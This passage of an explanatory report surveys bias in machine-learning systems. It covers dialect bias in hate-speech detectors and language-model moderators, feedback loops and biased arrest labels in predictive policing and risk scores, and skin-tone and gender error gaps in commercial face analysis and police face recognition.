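Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, left the labels unchanged and tried to stop the detector from basing its predictions on dialect. They used adversarial training, which penalises the detector when a second model can predict a text's dialect from the detector's internal representation of it. They describe the fall in false positives on African American English as substantial, but Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, call the improvement small.

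Zhou's team compared three other approaches on the Founta tweets, leaving out the spam and merging "hateful" and "abusive" into one toxic label:

- Debiased training: a helper model learns to predict toxicity from dialect alone, while the main model trains alongside it and so has less reason to learn that connection. The developers then discard the helper.
- Filtering: the main model trains on only a third of the tweets. One method, AFLite, drops tweets that very simple models get right, since these may contain shortcuts. Another, DataMaps, sorts tweets by how confidently a model learns their labels, and the team tried keeping the hard, ambiguous or easy ones.
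- Relabelling: the team used GPT-3, a language model, to translate toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into White-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic.

Each model was tested twice, first for its false positive rate on held-back tweets in African American English, and then for the share of tweets it flagged from users who had stated their race.

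| Method | False positive rate, African American English | White authors flagged | African American authors flagged | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 4.3 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 16.0% | 6.8% | 12.2% | 5.4 |
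| DataMaps, hard | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| DataMaps, easy | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 7.8 |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Debiased training barely reduced the gap. A version aimed at swear words cut the false positive rate on tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Filtering the training data gave mixed results. Keeping the hard tweets lowered false positives on the dialect but didn't narrow the gap between Black and White authors. AFLite narrowed that gap but didn't lower false positives on the dialect. Keeping the easy tweets made both problems worse.

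Relabelling did best on both tests, although it changed only 954 labels, 12% of the toxic labels on tweets in African American English. It replaced some of the wrong labels, which the other methods had to work around. The F1 score, a measure that combines missed toxic tweets with false alarms, fell from 92.3 to 91.6. Zhou and colleagues caution against relying on that score, because the test labels are biased too.

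About two-thirds of the gap between authors remained, and the size of the improvement is uncertain. The second test used 12,000 tweets. If the sample had the same mix of authors as the survey it came from, only about 1,100 were by African Americans, and the drop from 12.6% to 10.6% is about 20 tweets. The translations were also rough. In one example, GPT-3 turned a phrase with a swear word into "Retweet if you like this!", so the label may have changed because the swearing was removed, not because the dialect changed. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. The researchers present the method as a demonstration and advise against real use. They recommend that developers recruit speakers of the dialect to label the data.

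### One correct label or several

Relabelling assumes that each post has a correct label. Many dataset makers assume this too, and give annotators a detailed definition so that the label records whether a post breaks a rule, not whether it upset someone. This has a practical advantage, because a site must either remove a post or leave it up. However, definitions have not produced much agreement. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites German work in which annotators often disagreed about hate speech even with detailed guidelines. Sap and colleagues also note in the 2021 study that some of the datasets with clear definitions still had the dialect bias.

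Others hold that toxicity depends on the reader, and that disagreement is information worth keeping. They propose training on the spread of answers, or "soft labels". If two of five annotators call a post toxic, a majority vote records 0, while a soft label records 0.4. Training can then minimise

−[q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)]

where q is the share of annotators who said "toxic" and p is the model's predicted probability. For any one post this is lowest when p equals q, so the model learns to predict how divided people would be. A site could remove posts that nearly everyone finds toxic and send the divisive ones to a moderator.

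Soft labels record the minority's view but do not give it more weight. The greeting that 80% of annotators misread would get a soft label of about 0.8, and most sites would still hide it. Soft labels also count the ratings of people who judge anti-Black posts harmless because of their own racist beliefs, and there seems little reason for a detector to reproduce that view in proportion to their numbers. Someone therefore has to decide whose judgement counts. Sap and colleagues do not settle this, but they urge developers to consult the people their systems will affect and suggest predicting the ratings of particular groups separately.

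Some disagreements between annotators come from mistakes, and others are legitimate differences of opinion. An annotator who takes a friendly greeting for an insult has misunderstood it, and treating that reading as a legitimate perspective keeps the mistake in the data. But two people can understand every word of a vulgar joke and still disagree about whether it is hateful. Soft labels, which record how annotators' judgements were split, suit this second kind of disagreement. Avoiding misreadings requires annotators who know the dialect.

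### Language models as moderators and annotators

Most of the detectors in these studies are now obsolete. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, and platforms are turning to large language models, which can apply a written policy without a purpose-built training set. These models also learned from human text and ratings, including annotators' ratings of chatbot answers, so switching to them does not by itself remove the bias.

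Recent tests show a dialect gap in some systems but not others. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examined image generators' safety filters in five English dialects. One filter, PromptGuard, blocked 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23.4 percentage points more than in standard English. Another, SLD, blocked 0.6% and showed no such gap.

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three small language models to rate toxicity and found that their average accuracy in ten English dialects was within about two to four points of their accuracy in standard English. But software had generated the dialect versions from standard sentences, and these probably contained few of the reclaimed words that had caused problems earlier. Equal accuracy can also hide a bias toward rating dialect text as toxic, as the Davidson data showed, if extra false alarms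 are offset by fewer misses.

Posts are still harder to classify when their meaning depends on the speaker. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies opposing hate speech, but missed hostile posts that used coded language.

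In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each use as reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers measured each system's agreement with the annotators' majority judgement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all posts, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur reclaimed by Black communities, it was below zero for nearly every system. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, though its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

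Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some models and hurt others. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, improved most, with its F1 score for spotting reclaimed use rising from 0.45 to 0.64. The score rose because the model became more lenient about everything, including real abuse, not because it got better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory use.

These results may make the models look worse than they are, because the annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a description of the task. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* reports an experiment that varied the wording of simulated posts and the author's demographics. The larger models' decisions were close to those of 1,854 people, although demographic biases remained. This fits the 2019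 finding that annotators judge differently once they know who is speaking. Chance and Chang also tested GPT-4o and small open models, all well behind what a platform could use by late 2026, so their figures are a poor guide to the newest systems.

Developers also replace annotators with language models. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini matched 86.4% of 7,838 human labels. In 748 of the 1,066 disagreements, the model labelled something as hate when the human annotators had not, and the reverse happened in only 270. A detector trained on the model's labels would therefore probably flag more harmless posts than one trained on the human labels.

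*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that a majority vote among several language models was more consistent than human annotators, whose politics affected how often they used the label "hate speech". Consistent labels are easier to train on, but models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. If they all misread a dialect in the same way, the vote will be unanimous but wrong, and a developer would need labels from people who speak the dialect to detect the error.

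## Crime prediction trained on arrest records

Police and courts use two kinds of software to predict crime. One forecasts where crimes will happen, so that commanders can send patrols there. The other estimates how likely a person is to offend again, and judges and parole boards consult the score. The best-known of these scores is COMPAS, which Broward County, Florida, used. Developers train both kinds on police records because nobody has a complete list of crimes. For reoffending scores, the label is usually a new arrest.

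An offence leads to an arrest only if an officer is nearby or a witness calls, and the officer then decides to stop that person. If any of these steps differs between groups, the same amount of crime produces different numbers of arrests. The evidence is strongest for drug crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

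### Drug arrests and drug use in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They applied rates of use from a national health survey to a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

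They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on the police's drug records. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. If police had followed its forecasts throughout 2011, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

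An estimate based on national rates would miss a local cluster of drug use. The survey also counts users, while arrests may partly reflect open street dealing. These problems make the comparison rough, but they seem unlikely to explain all of the 200-fold difference. The forecasts were hypothetical because Oakland's police decided not to use the software, as Motherboard's *Minority retort: why Oakland police turned down predictive policing* describes.

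### How patrols produce their own evidence

PredPol creates a feedback loop by updating its forecasts with new records, some of which exist only because police patrolled an area it had flagged. When Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed in the areas the algorithm flagged, it predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in those areas.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the problem mathematically. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 60 recorded incidents and B with 40, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. The force has 100 patrols a month, and in either district one patrol in five finds a crime. The table gives the average number of records under two rules for assigning patrols.

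| | Patrols in proportion to records: A and B | A's share | All patrols to the district with more records: A and B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| After 1 month | 72 and 48 | 60% | 80 and 40 | 67% |
| After 5 months | 120 and 80 | 60% | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| After 10 months | 180 and 120 | 60% | 260 and 40 | 87% |

Under the first rule, which Ensign and colleagues studied, 60 patrols find 12 crimes in A and 40 patrols find 8 in B. The gap in records widens from 20 to 60 over ten months, but A's share stays at 60%. Retraining therefore never corrects the original error, and the error looks better supported as records accumulate. Under the second rule, A's share also grows. Real hot-spot software falls between the two rules because it flags a limited number of top-ranked areas.

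Chance also matters. In the model of Ensign and colleagues, one officer visits one district a day, with odds set by the records so far, and an early lucky find raises the odds of going back. A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution:

A's share ~ Beta(records in A at the start, records in B at the start)

With 60 and 40 records, the draw usually falls between 50% and 70%. With 3 and 2 records, the average is still 60%, but almost any split is possible.

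If crime rates differ even slightly, the model eventually sends every patrol to one district, though this can take a very long time. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a district where 10% of visits find a crime and another where 11% do. By their equations, if both districts start with 50 records, the second one's share reaches only 60% after about 7,000 new records.

The feedback loop runs faster when crime rates differ more between districts or the program discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts, where the one with higher estimated drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the model gradually discarded old records, it ended up sending all patrols there. Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and police discoveries count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate,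 the higher-use district's calculated share of patrols is about 60%, much closer to 56.7%.

### Discounting what patrols find

To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the incidents that police find in places they visit often. If 60% of patrols go to A, the program randomly drops 60% of the incidents that patrols find there, and 40% of those they find in B. In the example above, this leaves an average of 4.8 of A's 12 incidents and 4.8 of B's 8. Both districts now add the same number of records each month, and A's share drifts towards 50%.

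On average, this has the same effect as weighting each incident by the inverse of how often police visit the area. (Residents' reports need a separate adjustment.) Because the correction changes only the input data, a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code. In simulations on the Oakland data, PredPol's corrected forecasts were still noisy but centred on the correct split.

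The correction assumes that a patrol finds crime at the true local rate. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but officers in A stop twice as many people per shift, so 40% of patrols there find a crime, compared with 20% in B. The correction would adjust for the number of patrols but not for the number of stops per patrol, so it would still end up sending two-thirds of patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work when discovery and reporting rates differ from true crime rates.

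### Victims' reports as the label

PredPol reasonably replied to the Oakland study that its product uses neither arrests nor drug offences. The maker of HunchLab, another forecasting product, likewise said that its crime data came from victims. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, describe both replies and cite a trial in Pittsburgh, where 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to four arrests. Such patrols would add very little to the records. The feedback loop is a bigger danger for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, than for burglary or robbery.

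Akpinar and colleagues then tested whether victims' reports make a fair label. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, which covered whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Reporting rates ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, deleted the unreported crimes and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime.

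Usaquén had the highest rate of victimisation and the lowest rate of reporting, and the model predicted only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots there. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, the model predicted 126.1% of the true number. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares. A district average cannot show which neighbourhoods had the unreported crimes. The test was also close to a best case, because the simulated crimes followed the same type of model that the researchers trained, and in practice police rarely know reporting rates by district.

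It is hard to say which groups this bias would harm in the United States. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which victims reported 44% of assaults involving a Black offender and a Black victim, compared with 25–33% for other combinations. For burglary and robbery, victims' reports are probably a better label than arrests because they depend less on where police patrol, but they help little with drug crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for signs of uneven reporting in the records themselves by comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. It cautions that an unusual pattern does not show how much crime is missing.

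### Outcomes known only for some people

The data behind reoffending scores has another gap. A court can find out whether someone would reoffend or skip a hearing only by releasing them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a kind of selection bias in which an earlier decision, here the judge's, determines which cases get a meaningful label.

Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases in which the label was whether the defendant failed to appear. Only 0.01% of those denied bail failed to appear, because they were in jail. The researchers tried five ways of handling defendants whom the courts had detained:

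- Keep the recorded label, as if they would have appeared anyway.
- Label them all as failures to appear, as if the judge was always right.
- Drop them from the training data.
- Drop them, and give more weight to released defendants with similar files.
- Give each of them the outcome of the most similar released defendants.

Each method rests on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model. Reweighting made almost no difference compared with dropping the detained defendants. Reweighting could repair the gap only if the files contained everything that influenced the judges, because otherwise released defendants are a poor guide to how detained defendants with the same file would have behaved.

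Police searches create the same problem, since officers learn who is carrying a weapon only by stopping people. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, trained a model on New York's stop-and-frisk records and adjusted it to be fair among the people police had stopped. When they applied the model to the city's whole population, it still disadvantaged the groups police had disproportionately targeted.

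### How much hidden crime would change the verdict

COMPAS became famous through a dispute over which measure of fairness it should meet. Its defenders pointed out that it was calibrated: Black and White defendants with the same score went on to be rearrested at similar rates. But this treats arrests as ground truth. Fogliato and colleagues asked how wrong the arrest labels would have to be for the result to change. This is a sensitivity analysis, which varies an assumption that nobody can check and records when the conclusion flips. Their starting point is

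rearrest rate = (1 − γ) × reoffending rate

where γ is the share of reoffenders who escape arrest. Suppose half of the Black and half of the White defendants with a certain score are rearrested. If police catch every Black reoffender but miss one in ten White reoffenders, the true rate is 50% for Black defendants and 50 / 0.9 = 55.6% for White defendants. The score would then understate the risk of White defendants relative to Black ones.

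On the COMPAS data, calibration could fail if 4% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, beyond any hidden among Black defendants. At 7%, it could fail no matter how the hidden reoffenders were spread across the scores. In a second test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough if they all had a score of 8, and 30 were enough when the researchers limited how many could share one score.

Missing arrests can also make a calibrated score look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. If 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated. A developer who lowered White offenders' scores to correct the apparent error would then have introduced a bias.

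None of this shows that arrests are biased by these amounts, and 20 people at a single score is a worst case. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces the researchers' bounds but warns that sensitivity analysis can be "dangerously misleading" when its assumptions are unrealistic. But racial gaps of a few percentage points in the chance of arrest are quite plausible for minor offences, so calibration on rearrests is weak evidence that a score is fair.

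*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) challenges the common advice to give a model all the available data about defendants. A person's address, for example, can improve predictions of arrest because it reveals how heavily police patrol the area, but it can also raise the scores of people who are no more likely than others to offend.

### Arrests for violent crime

Defenders of arrest labels argue that the problem is much smaller for serious violence. Police have less discretion to ignore a murder than cannabis possession, and the racial mix of violent offenders described by victims roughly matches the mix of people arrested. Several recent evaluations of reoffending scores have therefore counted only violent rearrests.

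*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) checked this against police records from 16 states for 2007–2016, using incidents with one victim and one offender. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
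| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |

Police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders for assault and robbery, the reverse of the pattern for drug crime. Much of this difference reflects where the offenses occurred. In Memphis, 89% of offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, 57% of offenders were Black, and 54% of simple assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police cooperate less.

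The defenders' argument therefore holds fairly well for murder. It is weaker for robbery and assault, where a score trained on arrests would partly reflect which police force covers the area. The racial gap is small for rape, but about three-quarters of the recorded cases led to no arrest, so a score would badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders. The records also leave out crimes that police never heard about. Murder has the most reliable label, but fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the incidents were murders, so there is little data to train on.

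### Use and evidence in 2025 and 2026

Police are still adopting predictive tools, and some now do much more than map past crime. Laperruque (2026) reports in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that the US Border Patrol scans data from licence-plate readers and flags vehicles as suspicious based on their driving patterns. A 404 Media investigation, relayed on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026, found that Border Patrol units also analyse financial activity and pass tips to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the agency retrained such a system on the results of its stops, the labels would be selective, because the agency would have no results for the drivers it let pass.

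The Home Office announced plans in January 2026 to invest £115 million in PoliceAI, covering all 43 police forces in England and Wales. Open Rights Group describes the plan in a campaign notice, *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*, and says that London's Metropolitan Police uses crime-predicting technology. The money would also pay for administrative tools and facial recognition, so the total doesn't show how much would be spent on prediction.

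The evidence on whether forecasting reduces crime is mixed. Akpinar and colleagues report that a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction, while in the Pittsburgh trial serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) cites a study that found no significant difference in arrest rates by race or ethnicity between areas with algorithmic patrols and control areas. This is reassuring about arrests, but it does not show whether the forecasts sent patrols to the right places.

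Independent checks are rare because vendors have not released their raw data, as The Markup (2021) pointed out, and researchers still rely heavily on simulation. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), for example, uses records from Baltimore, treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, and applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood. The researchers expect that the direction of the bias could flip in longer simulations.

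## Face analysis that failed on darker-skinned women

In the hospital, hate-speech and policing cases, the main problem was the labels. Face-analysis software usually has sound labels, and the problem starts with whose photographs developers collect. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. All three were right about more than 99% of lighter-skinned men, but two of them misjudged more than a third of darker-skinned women. The companies released new versions within about six months, and a second test found much smaller gaps.

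### A test set of parliamentarians

Joy Buolamwini came to the subject by chance as a graduate student at MIT, while building an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads. The commercial face tracker it used worked badly for darker-skinned users. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, her team had to ask a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate the installation in public.

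A proper test needed many darker-skinned women, but the standard datasets had few. IJB-A, a US government test set designed to be geographically diverse, contained 500 people, of whom 4.4% were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin tones and their high share of women in parliament.

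A dermatologist gave each person a skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. They inferred gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance, and used only two gender categories because the programs did. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the finished set.

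The table shows the share of each group that the programs got wrong in April and May 2017.

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the photographs but accounted for 61–72% of the mistakes. For women with the darkest skin type, two of the programs were wrong more than 46% of the time, little better than random guessing.

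Skin tone alone does not explain the pattern, because Face++ was most accurate on darker-skinned men. It misclassified a third of darker-skinned women as men but almost never misclassified darker-skinned men as women, so it was heavily biased towards "male" for darker-skinned faces.

Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors, since default camera settings often suit lighter skin. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru separately analyzed the photographs of South African members of parliament, which were sharp and evenly lit and showed the widest range of skin tones. Microsoft's program got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no mistakes about anyone else. The other two programs also did far worse on darker-skinned women than on any other group. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though the South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned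 women.

### How missing faces cause errors and hide them

If 4% of the training faces belong to darker-skinned women, a model can misclassify a third of them and lose little more than one percentage point of overall accuracy, so it will mostly learn cues that work for everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the training photographs. Their explanation is an inference, because none of the companies had disclosed its training data.

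A test set with the same imbalance then hides the result. Suppose IBM's program had made errors at the rates in the table, but on a set with IJB-A's mix of people:

0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1%

The overall error falls from 12.1% to about 5%, and for Microsoft from 6.3% to about 2%, although neither program is any better for anyone. Real results on IJB-A would differ because its photographs vary more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru point to a face-recognition system whose developers reported 97.35% accuracy on a well-known collection of celebrity photographs that was, by one estimate, 77.5% male and 83.5% White.

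The way developers gather photographs can make the imbalance worse. Most large collections start with a program that searches for faces in pictures from the web. If the program tends to miss darker-skinned faces, it leaves those people out before anyone has counted them. Other automatic filters can remove a group from a dataset in the same way.

### The second test

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version that month, and Microsoft and Megvii followed in June. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested software from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which the first study had covered. The gap in the table is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

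| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37% | not tested | 31.37 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50% | not tested | 22.50 |

The gaps closed because the programs got better at recognising darker-skinned women, not worse at recognising lighter-skinned men. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 percentage points at Microsoft, 7.7 at IBM and 8.3 at Megvii, so there was no sign of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy that developers often worry about.

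All five programs still had their highest error rate on darker-skinned women. IBM's new version misclassified about one in six of them. Microsoft's misclassified roughly four women, too few to measure the gap precisely. The error rates also exclude photographs in which a program found no face, so they could understate the problem. Two online demonstrations had failed to find a face in Buolamwini's own picture, though official portraits are among the easiest photographs to analyze.

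Raji and Buolamwini attribute the improvements to the companies having been publicly named, and the poor results at Amazon and Kairos are consistent with that explanation. But nobody had tested those two companies' systems in 2017, so they may have been improving too. IBM told MIT Media Lab that it had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper".

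### What the companies changed

Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and test data, started collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It also said that errors for darker-skinned men and women had fallen by a factor of up to 20. In the second test, errors for darker-skinned women had fallen by a factor of about 14, which is the same order of magnitude as the company's claim.

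IBM said its new model used half a million images with "balanced types" and a different, more robust neural network. Megvii is harder to assess. Buolamwini wrote in the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* question-and-answer page that she had heard nothing from the company by February 2018. Yet Megvii's Face++ had the largest fall in errors of the three systems.

IBM and Microsoft changed the data and the model together, and neither published the make-up of its new training set, so the second test can't show how much of the gain came from the data. To separate the two effects, a company would have had to train its old model on the new data and its new model on the old data, then test both. Only the companies could have done this. As with Suresh and Guttag's smile detector, more varied photographs probably accounted for much of the gain.

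The new versions may also work better on this test than on other photographs. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the test photographs with anyone, but the 2018 paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the set, and IBM did so. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica, compared with the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only the answers about which its program was more than 99% confident.

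### Consent and misuse

Collecting more faces for training can raise consent and privacy problems. Axios' *IBM releases image data to improve facial recognition AI* (2018) describes IBM's plan to give other developers a diverse set of a million faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The people who uploaded the pictures had allowed others to reuse them, but neither they nor the people pictured had a chance to agree to their use in face recognition. A face is also harder to change than a password if the data leak. Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that the group, which Buolamwini leads, no longer distributes the parliamentarians' photographs because European privacy law now protects many of them, so outsiders can't easily repeat the original test.

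Buolamwini herself warns that authoritarian governments, personal enemies and aggressive marketers can abuse face analysis even if it is flawless. Better accuracy on darker skin could make it easier to track people whom police already watch more closely. But mistakes also do harm. Police in the United States arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after a face-recognition system misidentified him. Retraining could make such an arrest less likely, but it doesn't resolve whether police should run these searches at all.

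Some of the companies eventually withdrew their programs or restricted sales instead of continuing to repair them. In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to police. Microsoft later announced that it would retire gender classification, although by 2018 its program had the smallest gap of the five.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Guessing gender is a different task from recognising a person, and fixing one may not improve the other. Recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers, scores how similar two sets are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a reported match between two different people.

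NIST, the US government's measurement institute, tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019 and found demographic differences in most of them. When comparing two photographs, some algorithms produced false positives 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for White faces. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that Black women also had more false positives in searches of a police photo database. The algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were among the most accurate, so large gaps are avoidable.

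NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises its continuing tests, explains how under-representation can cause false positives. An algorithm trained on few faces from a group may give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in that group, so more of those pairs pass the shared threshold. This happens even with excellent photographs. Missed matches depend much more on picture quality, which suffers when dark skin is poorly lit, for example. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps remained in NIST's latest results.

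A British report, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), covers the Cognitec software that officers in every police force use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 consenting volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police. With no threshold set, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for someone in the database, so a developer who looked only at that figure would see almost nothing to fix.

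The gaps appeared when the person was not in the database, or when the laboratory applied a threshold.

| | False positives, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives for anyone, so a force could remove the gap in false positives without retraining. But the system then missed more matches, especially for Black men. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep using a version of the system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

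In these searches a false positive mainly threatens the people in the database, who may become suspects. How many of them belong to each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the searches followed national arrest figures, with a threshold of 0.7. Black women's share of the top false matches fell from 37% to 9%, and White men's rose from 4% to 29%. But Black women account for only about 1% of those arrests, so 9% is still far out of proportion. (The test database held equal numbers from each group, which exaggerates the effect.)

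The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier. The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

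A finding of "no significant difference" can mean that the gap is small or that the test was too small to detect it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to a match. Using video of the same volunteers walking through busy streets, the laboratory found that at a threshold of 40, Black women set off false alerts on 10.2% of their walks and White women on 0.2%. At 55, which some police deployments have used, it found no significant differences and judged the system equitable.

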